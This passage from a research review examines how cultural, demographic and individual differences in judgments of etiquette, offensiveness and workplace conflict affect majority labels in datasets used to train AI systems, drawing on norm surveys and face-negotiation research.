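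This example is weaker evidence than it looks. Davani and colleagues presented it as one of the comments with the most disagreement between regions, and they had chosen half of the comments because earlier annotators were likely to disagree about them. Small regional samples also produce opposite majorities by chance. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment and each region supplied three votes, the eight regions would split four against four 27% of the time. The example shows that the choice of region can decide a label, but repeating the study might put different regions on each side.

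### Predicting a person and predicting a majority

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a second analysis of the same ratings by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, measured how much individuals differ. It found significant differences in average ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. Giving half of the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them, so different interpretations of the term did not fully explain them.

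But individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The rest came from the comments themselves and from variation the model did not explain. Average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.19 in the Arab countries, but the spread of individual ratings within those regions was three or four times as large as that gap.

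Participants also completed a questionnaire about their moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about avoiding harm to others gave higher offensiveness ratings, by 0.14 for each point on the questionnaire's scale. The estimated effect of a country's average level of care was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Davani and colleagues conclude that personal values matter more than national ones, which is a stronger conclusion than these estimates support.

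The ecological fallacy is treating a fact about a group as a fact about each of its members. In the invented case, most members of group A object to correcting the manager, but three in ten do not. The fallacy can also mislead a researcher who recruits one person from group B to represent its view, because there is a one-in-five chance that this person will object to the act, as most of group A does.

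*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual answers. The researchers trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 American annotators would rate the toxicity of online comments. Adding the annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, and the model did about as well when the researchers shuffled people into random groups. But group membership may have had little to add because even the basic model learned separately from each annotator's past ratings.

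A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), addressed this objection by training a language model to predict five kinds of judgment, including how polite an email is and how offensive a comment is. For annotators whose ratings were not in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text brought almost no improvement. For annotators whose ratings were in the training data, an identification number helped much more than demographics did. Demographics mainly helped with annotators who had an unusual combination of attributes, which in effect identified them as individuals.

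These results are a serious objection to the idea that a demographic profile can stand in for a person's judgment. They are weaker evidence about countries, because neither study gave the model the annotators' nationality. They also don't show that majority labels are unaffected by who is in the pool. Suppose that in two groups of equal size, 60% of the first and 40% of the second call an act inappropriate. Group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance in the answers, and guessing each person's answer from their group would be wrong 40% of the time. But 51 annotators from the first group would produce the label "inappropriate" about 93% of the time, and 51 from the second group about 7% of the time. A majority vote turns a modest difference between groups into opposite labels, and hiring more annotators from the same group makes this worse.

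The make-up of the annotator pool affects the majority label most when opinion is close to evenly divided. If 15% of one group and 5% of another object to an act, majority votes in both groups will almost always produce the same label. How often the make-up of the pool matters therefore depends on how many of a dataset's items divide opinion closely.

### From safety ratings to etiquette

All eight analyses by Saakyan and colleagues concern safety, and judging whether a comment is hateful differs from judging whether correcting a manager is rude. Two sets of results that use Social Chemistry 101 are more directly relevant to everyday conduct.

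Forbes and colleagues looked for demographic differences among their annotators, using the 400 rules that fifty people had each classified, and found only small ones. The largest was that women gave slightly higher estimates than men of how many people would probably agree with the judgment of an action (regression coefficient 0.104). For cultural pressure, the only significant factor was the political leaning of the annotator's state (coefficient 0.023). For how good or bad the action was, the results table lists only education (coefficient 0.025), although the text also mentions gender and age.

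These small numbers are weak evidence that groups agree about manners. When annotators rated how good or bad an action was, they were recording the rule writer's view, so those who disagreed with a rule could still give the same answer as everyone else. The annotators were also longtime US residents, so Forbes and colleagues could compare American women with American men but could learn little about how people in Mexico or Japan see the same rules.

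For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 612 volunteers from many countries through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The volunteers rated 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101 on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". The original annotators had marked all 300 as controversial, with about half of people likely to agree. The researchers averaged the ratings of each situation within each cultural zone and correlated these averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They ran the same test on 300 statements from a hate-speech dataset.

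| Zone where volunteers had lived longest | Number of etiquette ratings | Correlation with Social Chemistry 101 | Correlation with hate-speech labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
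| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset aligns best with people from English-speaking countries, as expected given its annotators. The etiquette column only partly supports this. The Confucian zone, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, scored within 0.01 of the English-speaking zone and well above Protestant Europe. If the labels simply reflected Western manners, Protestant Europe should have scored above the Confucian zone.

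Group size also complicates the comparison. English-speaking volunteers supplied about 28 ratings per situation, and Latin Americans supplied fewer than one. Averaging many ratings cancels out most personal quirks, so the Latin American correlation would probably be lower even if the two groups had identical norms. Sample size can't explain all the differences between the correlations, since the Baltic zone reached 0.73 with only 140 ratings, but it makes the lower ones hard to interpret.

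The procedure could also have pushed volunteers towards agreement. After each answer, the website showed them how an AI system and other people from their own country had rated the same situation. Volunteers who saw that their answers differed might have adjusted later ones, which would make each country look more united than it is.

Raters disagreed by gender as well as by country. Women's average rating of "telling a woman what to do" fell in the "bad" range, while men's fell in the "okay" range. Social Chemistry 101 drew on similar numbers of men and women, so neither view had a large built-in advantage. A pool of mostly men could have produced a different label, even with no annotators from abroad.

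The table also roughly indicates whether the safety findings carry over to manners. In seven of the eight other zones, the gap from the English-speaking zone was larger for hate speech than for etiquette, and in the Latin American zone the two gaps were equal. On this evidence, the safety datasets may overstate how often people from different countries would disagree about everyday conduct. However, the hate-speech test had fewer than half as many ratings, so chance would have lowered its correlations more. An average over 300 situations can also hide large differences on particular norms, such as whether an employee may contradict a manager in front of colleagues.

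## How much do everyday norms differ between societies?

Psychologists have measured national differences in everyday norms more directly than AI researchers have. Their largest survey is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies took part, nearly all of them online. They rated how appropriate particular behaviors are in particular places, on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

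The survey combined 15 behaviours (including arguing, crying, shouting in anger, cursing, flirting and eating) with 10 situations (including the workplace, a job interview, a funeral, a bus and a party). Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, and an average of 54 people per society rated each one. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, with positive numbers for appropriate behaviour, and averaged them within each society. Participants gave their own opinions, which Social Chemistry 101's annotators often did not.

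The 90 societies rank the combinations in much the same order. This surprised the researchers, as they describe in *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*. Ratings varied much more between behaviours in the same society than between societies for the same behaviour. In the article itself, they call the variation between societies "relatively small".

For a specific behaviour in a specific setting, such as crying at the workplace, the article shows each society's average only as a colour on a chart. A second chart gives worldwide averages, apparently ordered from strictest to most permissive. The workplace is in the middle, more permissive than a job interview, a funeral, a library or a cinema. Shouting in anger, cursing and arguing are the least acceptable behaviours overall, while crying is near the permissive end.

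Part of the agreement between societies comes from the choice of items. Because the survey pairs every behaviour with every situation, it includes extreme items that few people anywhere would disagree about, such as singing in a job interview (inappropriate) and talking in a park (appropriate). These make the rankings look similar even if societies disagree about the items in between. Social Chemistry 101 probably has more of the in-between cases, since many of its situations came from confessions and quarrels. The survey also lacks some items on which societies might have differed most. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers left kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia, and kissing and flirting out of the survey in Kuwait.

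The exact wording of an item also matters. IESE Business School's *The global grammar of workplace norms* (2025), an article about the survey from a co-author's university, tells managers that professional norms are more universal than they may appear. Its example is that people almost everywhere object to kissing an interviewer on the cheek, but the survey asked about kissing on the mouth. Forbes and colleagues use greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek to illustrate how much norms vary.

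### Three reasons to disapprove

To find out what people object to, the researchers asked participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour. The options included three concerns:

- **Vulgarity:** the behaviour is coarse or indecent, such as kissing in a job interview.
- **Inconsiderateness:** it has bad consequences for other people, such as laughing out loud in a library.
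- **Lack of sense:** it does the person no good, such as reading a newspaper at the cinema.

Whether people find something vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour, which accounts for 91% of the variation in that concern across the 150 combinations. Behaviour accounts for only 40% of the variation in inconsiderateness and 21% in lack of sense, so these depend much more on the situation. Rules of thumb that leave out the setting are therefore less reliable for these two concerns. Omitting the setting matters little for "it is vulgar to curse", but "it is inconsiderate to laugh out loud" is true in a library and not at a party.

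People in different societies largely agree about which concern a behaviour raises. Eriksson and colleagues split the societies in half by their moral values and compared the answers. The correlations between the halves were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. The societies differ more in how much weight they give each concern.

The researchers explain these differences by what they call individualistic morality, the priority a society gives to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. They measured it with nine dilemmas, including one in which someone must either cause pain to a person or be disloyal to their kin. Average scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. For each additional point, people rated behaviour 0.28 points more appropriate on a scale that spans five points. The 3.2-point gap between Ethiopia and Sweden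 therefore predicts a difference of about 0.9 points in their average ratings. Individualistic morality accounts for 57% of the variation in societies' average ratings.

More individualistic societies are especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but they give more weight to inconsiderateness and lack of sense. These specific effects are less than half the size of the general effect, but they can reverse which of two societies is stricter. Societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema, for example, tend to have looser norms about laughing in a park. A single score for how harsh a country's annotators are would miss such reversals, as Saakyan and colleagues' zone term did for safety ratings. The later *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to predict 76% of the variance in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours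 across 42 societies.

Participants also rated how common each behaviour was. Across the 150 combinations, the worldwide averages for commonness and appropriateness correlate at 0.84. NormBank merges what is usual with what is required, and this may therefore cause fewer errors than its definitions suggest. The correlation doesn't show whether people avoid what others condemn or condemn what they rarely see. The researchers found signs of the second pattern in individualistic societies, where people judged uncommon behaviour more harshly. Once they accounted for commonness, the extra weight those societies seemed to give to lack of sense almost disappeared.

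### Tight and loose cultures

An older theory sorts societies by how strong their norms are. Tight cultures have many strong norms and tolerate little deviation from them, while loose cultures have weaker norms and accept a wider range of behaviour. Michele Gelfand, a cultural psychologist, and her colleagues tested the theory in a 2011 comparison of 33 countries. *Norwegians give each other little room for manoeuvre* (2011), an article from NHH, the business school that ran the Norwegian part, reports that the comparison had 6,800 respondents. Norway, Pakistan, India, Malaysia and South Korea were among the tightest countries, and the Netherlands, Brazil and the United States were looser. In Behavioral Scientist's *Understanding Cultural Differences Around Social Norms*, Gelfand also describes Japan and Singapore as tight and Greece as loose.

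However, "tight" can refer either to how tight people perceive their own society to be or to how strictly they judge particular behaviours. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* compares the two in 83 societies, using the Global Study's 150 items to measure strictness. They are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 across these societies and 0.05 in Gelfand's original data. The strictness scores appear to be each society's average rating with the sign reversed, so higher numbers mean more disapproval.

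| Society | Norm strictness | Perceived tightness | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | −0.44 | 4.03 | 356 |
| Singapore | −0.05 | 4.66 | 202 |
| United Kingdom | 0.07 | 4.09 | 210 |
| Philippines | 0.11 | 4.43 | 222 |
| United States | 0.16 | 3.94 | 832 |
| India | 0.23 | 4.19 | 286 |
| China | 0.27 | 4.41 | 209 |
| Vietnam | 0.30 | 4.20 | 148 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 3.57 | 928 |
| Japan | 0.51 | 4.35 | 417 |
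| Nigeria | 0.52 | 4.11 | 341 |
| Rwanda | 1.03 | 4.47 | 257 |

Singapore has the highest perceived tightness of all 83 societies, yet its participants judged behaviour slightly more leniently than Americans did. Brazilians described their society as loose but judged behaviour more strictly than people in about three-quarters of the other societies. A dataset's results may therefore depend on which question its makers ask. Social Chemistry 101's question about cultural pressure could rank countries differently from a question about whether the behaviour is acceptable.

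Of the four countries that Mushro names as major centres of annotation, India, Vietnam and the Philippines are within 0.14 points of the United States, and Nigeria is 0.36 points stricter. Even differences this small can change a majority label. Suppose Nigerians rate every behaviour 0.36 points lower than Americans do, and individual ratings in both countries have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If Americans rate a behaviour 0.2 points above the midpoint on average, roughly 55% of them would call it appropriate, compared with 46% of Nigerians, so the majority labels would be opposite. If Americans instead rate it 1.5 points above the midpoint, about 84% of them and 78% of Nigerians would approve, and the labels would match. Two societies can therefore rank behaviours identically and still produce different labels for those near the midpoint.

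### How far to trust the country averages

The Global Study used convenience samples of people who were easy to reach, recruited through email, social media and survey companies. At least 55% of participants were students and the average age was 27, so many had probably spent little time in the workplaces they were judging. The researchers recorded education and subjective social status, but their list of demographic questions doesn't include occupation.

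Some checks suggest that the samples are still informative. Societies' scores on questions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce correlated at 0.72 with results from nationally representative surveys, and scores on religious belief correlated at 0.81. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used the survey to test AI models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They found that students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples across 54 societies. The 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because students made up much of the full samples and so were partly being compared with themselves. Agreement with national surveys on abortion or religion also doesn't establish that students' answers reflect what office workers think about crying at work.

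Only 15,599 participants passed an attention check, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. The main results on differences between societies were similar when the researchers excluded those who failed, so careless answers probably don't explain the differences.

The morality scale may also lack full measurement invariance, meaning that the same score may not mean the same thing in every society. Answers to the nine dilemmas were related in a similar way across societies, but people in some societies answered particular dilemmas differently from what their overall score would predict. Eriksson and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing societies' scores. This makes the estimated effect of individualistic morality less certain, but it doesn't affect the finding that societies rank the 150 combinations similarly, because that finding doesn't use the scale.

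A country average also hides disagreement within the country. India's strictness score summarises the answers of 286 people, so it can't show whether they differed by region, religion or class. If the ratings resemble those in Davani and colleagues' study of offensive comments, individuals within a country differ from one another far more than countries do.

### What changed in twenty years

Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand's team had asked about 12 of the same behaviours in the same 10 situations, so Eriksson and colleagues could compare ratings about twenty years apart in 22 societies. The table shows some of the changes, averaged over the 10 situations.

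| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where it became more acceptable, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Crying became more acceptable in every society, and arguing became less acceptable in 19 of the 22. The average shift for crying is larger than the gap in overall strictness between the United States and Nigeria. But that average covers parties, buses and funerals as well as workplaces, so it doesn't show how much attitudes to crying at work changed. The data also don't support the claim in IESE Business School's article that crying in front of others is now widely accepted in most societies, because an average can rise by half a point and still be below the midpoint.

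Norms changed very little overall, and most behaviours that people considered inappropriate in 2000 were still considered inappropriate in 2023. The general shift towards permissiveness was only 0.03 points on the five-point range, although a summary by the John Templeton Foundation describes societies everywhere as getting a bit looser.

Vulgar behaviour became less acceptable on the whole, though the researchers had expected it to become more acceptable as purity lost importance. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as a way of offending others, and therefore as a kind of harm. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it doesn't fit every case. They cite cursing as a vulgar behaviour that became less acceptable, but their own figures show that its average rating rose slightly.

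Some of the change may come from differences between the samples, even though the researchers adjusted for age and gender. The earlier participants also rated every combination, while the later ones rated only some. Neither difference easily explains why crying and arguing moved in opposite directions in nearly every society. If the later participants had simply been more generous, they would have rated both behaviours as more acceptable.

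Majority labels can therefore go out of date. With the same assumed spread of 1.5 points, a rise of 0.56 points in crying's rating would lift approval from 40% to about 55%, and a correct label of "inappropriate" would become wrong. But if crying has kept gaining acceptance at the average rate since Social Chemistry 101 appeared in 2020, its rating has risen by only about 0.15 points, which would lift approval from 40% to 44%. Two surveys are too few to show whether the change was steady.

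Few labels in a six-year-old dataset are likely to have flipped, but those that have would tend to be too strict about crying and too lenient about arguing. A developer who has only the majority labels can't tell which ones to check first.

### Chinese answers and American rules

The Global Study asked about a fixed list of behaviours. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared norms that people had expressed in their own words. They matched situations from Social Chemistry 101 with questions on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer website. GPT-3 then extracted rules of thumb from the most upvoted answer to each question. For each American rule, it chose the most relevant Chinese one and judged whether the two agreed. Three people who had each lived for at least ten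 years in both cultures checked the results and overturned GPT-3's judgment in 38% of cases.

The final dataset has 3,069 pairs. In 35% of them the two rules agreed, in 14% they contradicted each other, and in 51% they were unrelated, often because the situations didn't really match. Excluding the unrelated pairs, 29% were contradictory. This suggests more disagreement than the Global Study does, but the two figures measure different things, because people post questions about situations that puzzle them and seldom about ordinary behavior such as talking in a park.

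The definition of a contradiction was also broad. In the example that CH-Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3, the American rule is that you should attend your friend's wedding, and the Chinese rule is that your friend will understand if you cannot. One person could easily believe both. In another pair, the American rule is against being a "tattle-tale", and the Chinese rule is that it is not wrong to report a student who cheats. Many Americans would probably accept the Chinese rule if asked about cheating specifically.

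Each rule in a pair also comes from a narrow source. The American rule is usually one crowdworker's sentence, and the Chinese rule comes from one popular answer on Zhihu, a website subject to censorship. More than 80% of Zhihu's users have at least a bachelor's degree, while 44% of Social Chemistry 101's annotators reported a bachelor's degree as their level of education. Some of the apparent differences between China and America could therefore be differences between graduates and non-graduates.

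The written answers contain details that a survey of fixed items leaves out. In one, a Zhihu user explains that it is wrong to contradict elders to their face, even when they are mistaken, but that you can try reasoning with them when few people are around. The Global Study's item about arguing at the workplace doesn't specify who the other person is or who is listening. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study hierarchical settings, where concerns about authority and loyalty matter. People in 90 societies may agree that arguing at work is worse than arguing in a park and still disagree about whether an employee may correct a manager in a meeting.

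## How do norms for handling conflict at work differ between cultures?

The Global Study of Everyday Norms asked about arguing in general, while conflict researchers ask about particular disputes, including what people did and whose embarrassment they were trying to prevent. Their surveys fairly consistently find that Chinese and Japanese people report avoiding conflict more than Americans do. The evidence is mixed on whether Americans push harder to get their own way.

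In everyday use, assertiveness means stating one's wishes, disagreement or complaints openly and directly. In Thomas and Kilmann's model of conflict, however, it means trying to get what you want, which a person can do without saying much. GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership, defines it as how "assertive, confrontational, and aggressive" people are with one another. An employee who calmly tells a manager that a deadline is impossible is assertive in the everyday sense but not aggressive, so a country's GLOBE assertiveness score is only indirect evidence about whether its people approve of speaking up.

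### Five styles and the case against silence

Many studies of conflict sort people's behaviour into five styles, based on how much someone cares about their own outcome and how much they care about the other person's. The table uses the example of two colleagues who want the same week off.

| Style | Concern for own outcome | Concern for the other's outcome | What one colleague might do |
|---|---|---|---|
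| Competing | High | Low | Insist on having the week |
| Collaborating | High | High | Ask why each of them needs it and look for a plan that suits both |
| Compromising | Moderate | Moderate | Offer to split the week |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Not raise the subject |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Give up the week |

Researchers also call the competing style dominating or forcing, the collaborating style integrating or problem-solving, and the accommodating style obliging or yielding.

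An employee who keeps quiet about a disagreement can be protecting a colleague's face, meaning their public standing. This model, however, defines avoiding as having little concern for either side's outcome. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey (2003), in *Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict*, found that people who were more concerned about the other person's face during a conflict reported more avoiding (a correlation of 0.27). If avoiding showed indifference to the other person, the correlation should have been zero or negative.

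The two accounts can be reconciled because the five-style model is about outcomes and the face-based account is about public standing. Someone who ignores a colleague's mistake in a budget meeting spares the colleague embarrassment but leaves them with the wrong budget. This shows high concern for the colleague's face and low concern for their outcome. Mentioning the mistake after the meeting could spare the colleague public embarrassment and still let them correct the budget.

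The word "avoiding" also covers different acts. In *Social face concerns and conflict avoidance of Chinese employees...* (2011), 132 Chinese employees recalled a time when they had avoided a conflict with a supervisor. The paper distinguishes yielding, outflanking, delay and passive aggression. Employees concerned about the supervisor's face tended to yield or delay, while those concerned about their own tended towards passive aggression. A rule of thumb such as "it's bad to avoid conflict at work" would apply both to waiting for a better moment and to quietly undermining the boss.

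### Face-negotiation theory

Stella Ting-Toomey, a communication researcher, proposed face-negotiation theory in 1988 to explain why conflict styles differ between cultures. According to the theory, people everywhere try to maintain face, which conflict puts at risk, but culture affects whose face they protect. In individualist cultures, people put personal goals first and learn to see themselves as independent, so they mainly protect their own face and tend to compete. In collectivist cultures, people put the goals of their family, workplace or nation first and see themselves through their relationships, so they pay more attention to the other person's face and tend to avoid conflict.

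Earlier researchers had used face to explain their results without measuring it. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey measured it in 768 students in China, Japan, Germany and the United States. Each student recalled a recent conflict with someone of the same gender and ethnic group, then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column of the table below gives the gap between the averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

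| What students reported | Germany and US | China and Japan | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for own face | 3.55 | 3.65 | 0.12 |
| Concern for the other's face | 3.15 | 3.43 | 0.40 |
| Competing | 3.05 | 3.07 | 0.02 |
| Collaborating | 3.22 | 2.97 | 0.30 |
| Avoiding | 2.16 | 3.03 | 0.90 |

The two groups differ by far the most in avoiding conflict. If individual scores follow a bell curve, about 51% of the Chinese and Japanese students scored above the midpoint for avoiding, compared with 21% of the German and American students. If five students were then drawn at random from each group, the chance that most of them reported avoiding their conflict would be about 52% in the first group and 6% in the second. This is a descriptive norm, because the students reported what they did, not what they approved of. The groups also overlap considerably. In a random pair with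 one student from each group, the German or American would be the more avoidant about a quarter of the time.

The results only partly support the theory. The two groups reported the same amount of competing, and the Chinese and Japanese students were slightly more concerned about their own face, contrary to the theory. Face also explains less of the difference in avoiding than the theory suggests. Concern for face accounted for 8% of the variation in avoiding, and adding the students' culture and their view of themselves raised this to 21%, so much of the cultural difference remains after accounting for face. For competing, face accounted for all of the explained variation (19% of the total), but the cultural groups did not differ in how much they competed.

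The measurements have problems too. The questions about seeing oneself as independent had low reliability in Germany, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey also cite a 2002 study by Cai and Fink, who found that individualists and collectivists interpreted four of the five styles differently, with competing the only exception. If a Japanese student sees avoiding as tact and an American sees it as cowardice, their scores may reflect what they are willing to admit as well as what they did.

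The theory explains differences between individuals better than differences between countries. *Self-construal, face concerns and conflict management strategies* (Yamini, Fousiani and Wisse, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 254 results from 33 studies. People more concerned about their own face were more likely to compete, while those more concerned about the other person's face were more likely to collaborate or accommodate. People who saw themselves through their relationships were more likely to avoid conflict, to the extent that they cared about the other person's face. These results support the links between self-image, face and behaviour, but those links can hold within every country without explaining why countries differ.

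### Surveys of managers and simulated negotiations

In *Conflict Management Style*, Morris, Williams and colleagues (1998) surveyed young managers in the United States, China, the Philippines and India. Chinese managers relied more on avoiding conflict, and American managers relied more on competing. The researchers attributed the avoiding to the high value Chinese managers placed on conformity and tradition, and the competing to the value American managers placed on individual achievement. These values may account for some of the cultural difference that face leaves unexplained. For example, a manager who follows a tradition that juniors don't contradict seniors might stay quiet even when speaking up would not embarrass the senior person.

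Other surveys found similar patterns. *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict*, an early test of Ting-Toomey's theory, compared 965 students in Japan, China, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The Americans reported more competing than the Japanese and Koreans, while the Chinese and Taiwanese reported more accommodating and avoiding. The textbook *Communicating Strategically in the Workplace* describes a survey of 1,792 people in India, Ireland, Thailand and the United States. Indians and Thais were more likely to avoid or accommodate, and the Irish and Americans preferred to compete.

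But when researchers observed negotiations instead of asking about past conflicts, Chinese participants often competed. Ma's *Competing or Accommodating* found that Chinese participants in several simulated business negotiations preferred compromising and competing. *Need for approval from others and face concerns as predictors of interpersonal conflict outcome* (Lun, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment by Aslani and colleagues in which Qatari and Chinese students negotiated more competitively than American students and achieved less for the two sides together.

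Aslani and colleagues told participants that they were negotiating with someone from outside their group. This may explain the apparent contradiction, because people who protect a colleague's face to keep the peace within a team have less reason to do so for a stranger. A rule that people from China avoid conflict would be wrong for many negotiations, even if it were right for team meetings. It would also be unclear whether a colleague from another department should be treated as a teammate or an outsider.

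In a 1995 study of negotiations between Americans and Taiwanese, Drake found that personality and the situation influenced the negotiators' conflict styles more than culture did. *Intercultural Sensitivity and Conflict Management Styles in Cross-Cultural Organizational Situations* (Tong and Chen, 2008) cites this study.

In a 2005 meta-analysis, Holt and DeVore found that men reported competing more in conflicts than women did, while women reported compromising more. The gender mix of an annotator pool could therefore also affect labels about confrontation.

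### Dignity, honour and face

The contrast between individualism and collectivism puts East Asian and Middle Eastern societies in the same category, although they may differ in how they treat an insult. Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, distinguish three "cultural logics", each with its own account of what gives a person worth:

- **Dignity:** Every individual has a worth that nobody else can take away, and is personally accountable for their actions.
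- **Honour:** Worth depends on respect that people can win or lose, both for themselves and for their family or group, so they need to defend it.
- **Face:** Other people grant someone standing for preserving harmony and order within the group. Hierarchy and humility matter a great deal.

Suppose a colleague makes a belittling remark in a meeting. An employee guided by dignity might let it pass because the remark doesn't change their worth, or might calmly object because the colleague should answer for it. An employee guided by honour might feel obliged to reply in front of everyone, because others would respect them less if they let it pass. An employee guided by face might say nothing in the meeting to avoid a scene. Silence can therefore come from dignity or face, and a public reply from dignity or honour. A label that records only whether the behaviour was acceptable would not distinguish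 these reasons.

Researchers usually associate dignity with northern Europe and the northern United States, honour with the Mediterranean, the Middle East and the American South, and face with East Asia. Even a pool of only American annotators may therefore include people who disagree about whether an insult needs a response.

*Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute of Individuals...* (Smith, Easterbrook and colleagues, 2021) tested a short measure of dignity, honor and face logics on students in 24 nations. Students rated how well three statements described the people around them. The face statement, for example, said that people think they should be "extremely careful not to embarrass others". Lun and colleagues analysed the same data and found that students were more concerned about the other person's face in places where respondents generally saw this carefulness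 as common.

The measure is crude, however, because it has only one statement for each logic. The researchers also scored each student's three answers relative to one another, so a high score for one logic tends to lower the others. This probably explains part of the strong negative correlation between dignity and face across the samples (−0.72). In an earlier comparison of eight nations, respondents from supposed honour and face cultures didn't rate the honour and face statements differently.

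Smith and colleagues argue against calling any nation an honour culture or a face culture, because the logics of dignity, honour and face occur everywhere, and nations differ mainly in how often circumstances bring each one out. Individuals also differ in whether they accept the local ideals. In two experiments, Leung and Cohen found that the type of person who behaved most helpfully and honestly in one culture was the type least likely to do so in another. A dataset that recorded one rule for each culture would describe people who accept its ideals more accurately than people who reject them.

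### GLOBE's assertiveness scores

Most of the studies above relied on students. GLOBE surveyed over 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures, who had more workplace experience. The managers rated how assertive people in their society are and, in separate questions, how assertive people should be. GLOBE calls the first set of ratings "practices" and the second "values". The practice scores show a descriptive norm as managers perceive it, and the value scores an injunctive norm.

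A developer can draw opposite lessons from the two scores. Suppose managers in one society rate people's assertiveness at 3.5 out of 7 but say that it should be 5. A developer who used only the practice score might train a chatbot to advise employees there to keep their complaints to themselves, even though the managers would like people to speak up more.

*Appendix 6 Descriptive Statistics GLOBE Cultural Practices* lists practice scores for a group of mainly English-speaking countries and a group of Middle Eastern countries. Both groups averaged 4.14. The United States scored 4.55, almost the same as Turkey (4.53) and Morocco (4.52), while New Zealand scored 3.42, below Kuwait's 3.63.

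These figures don't support treating "Western" as a synonym for assertive. They also suggest that requiring annotators to speak English doesn't ensure a consistent view of confrontation, because New Zealand and the United States differ by 1.13 points. But the managers who gave the scores were describing people in general and may have used different standards. A New Zealander who considers a raised voice aggressive could give a lower score than an American who hears raised voices every week, or a higher score for the same behaviour. Managers' views of how openly people speak at work may also differ from those of the people who report to them.

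### How much depends on the country?

Matsumoto (2018) criticises researchers for treating an average difference between two countries as a description of their cultures, for example by calling America "individualistic" and Japan "collectivistic". Differences within countries can be as important for annotation as those between them. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, combined many earlier studies and found that European Americans were not more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos.

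Many conflict studies use country scores for individualism published by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede instead of measuring it directly. Oetzel and Ting-Toomey, for example, classified China as collectivist based on Hofstede's score for Hong Kong. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025) report that The Culture Factor, the advisory firm associated with Hofstede's framework, revised its individualism scores in October 2023 because of concerns about the accuracy of the originals. Older studies that sorted countries by the original scores may therefore have misclassified some of them.

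In a study by Lun and colleagues, 5,064 students from 24 nations, divided into 29 samples, each described a recent conflict. Only about 10% of the variation in concern for face was between samples, and the rest was between individuals in the same sample. A student's country was therefore a weak predictor of how much they worried about embarrassing someone.

When opinion is closely divided, the majority label can differ from one country to another even if only 10% of the variation in opinion is between countries. Suppose people worldwide are evenly split on whether it is rude to embarrass a colleague in a meeting. With that 10% share, about 63% of people would call it rude in a country one standard deviation above the average for all countries, compared with about 37% in a country one standard deviation below.

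The relationship between the two people in the conflict mattered at least as much as the country. After accounting for age and gender, students who described a conflict with a romantic partner were about half a standard deviation more concerned about the other person's face than those who described one with someone from work or college. By comparison, a sample typically differed from the overall average by about a third of a standard deviation. Work conflicts also produced the most concern for one's own face and the least satisfactory outcomes. Findings about quarrels with friends and family may therefore make people seem gentler than they are at work.

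A serious limitation is that only about 14% of the students described a conflict with someone from work or college. Among the Americans, only 19 out of 289 did. Students also reported their own behaviour, and may have remembered themselves as more considerate than the other person would remember them.

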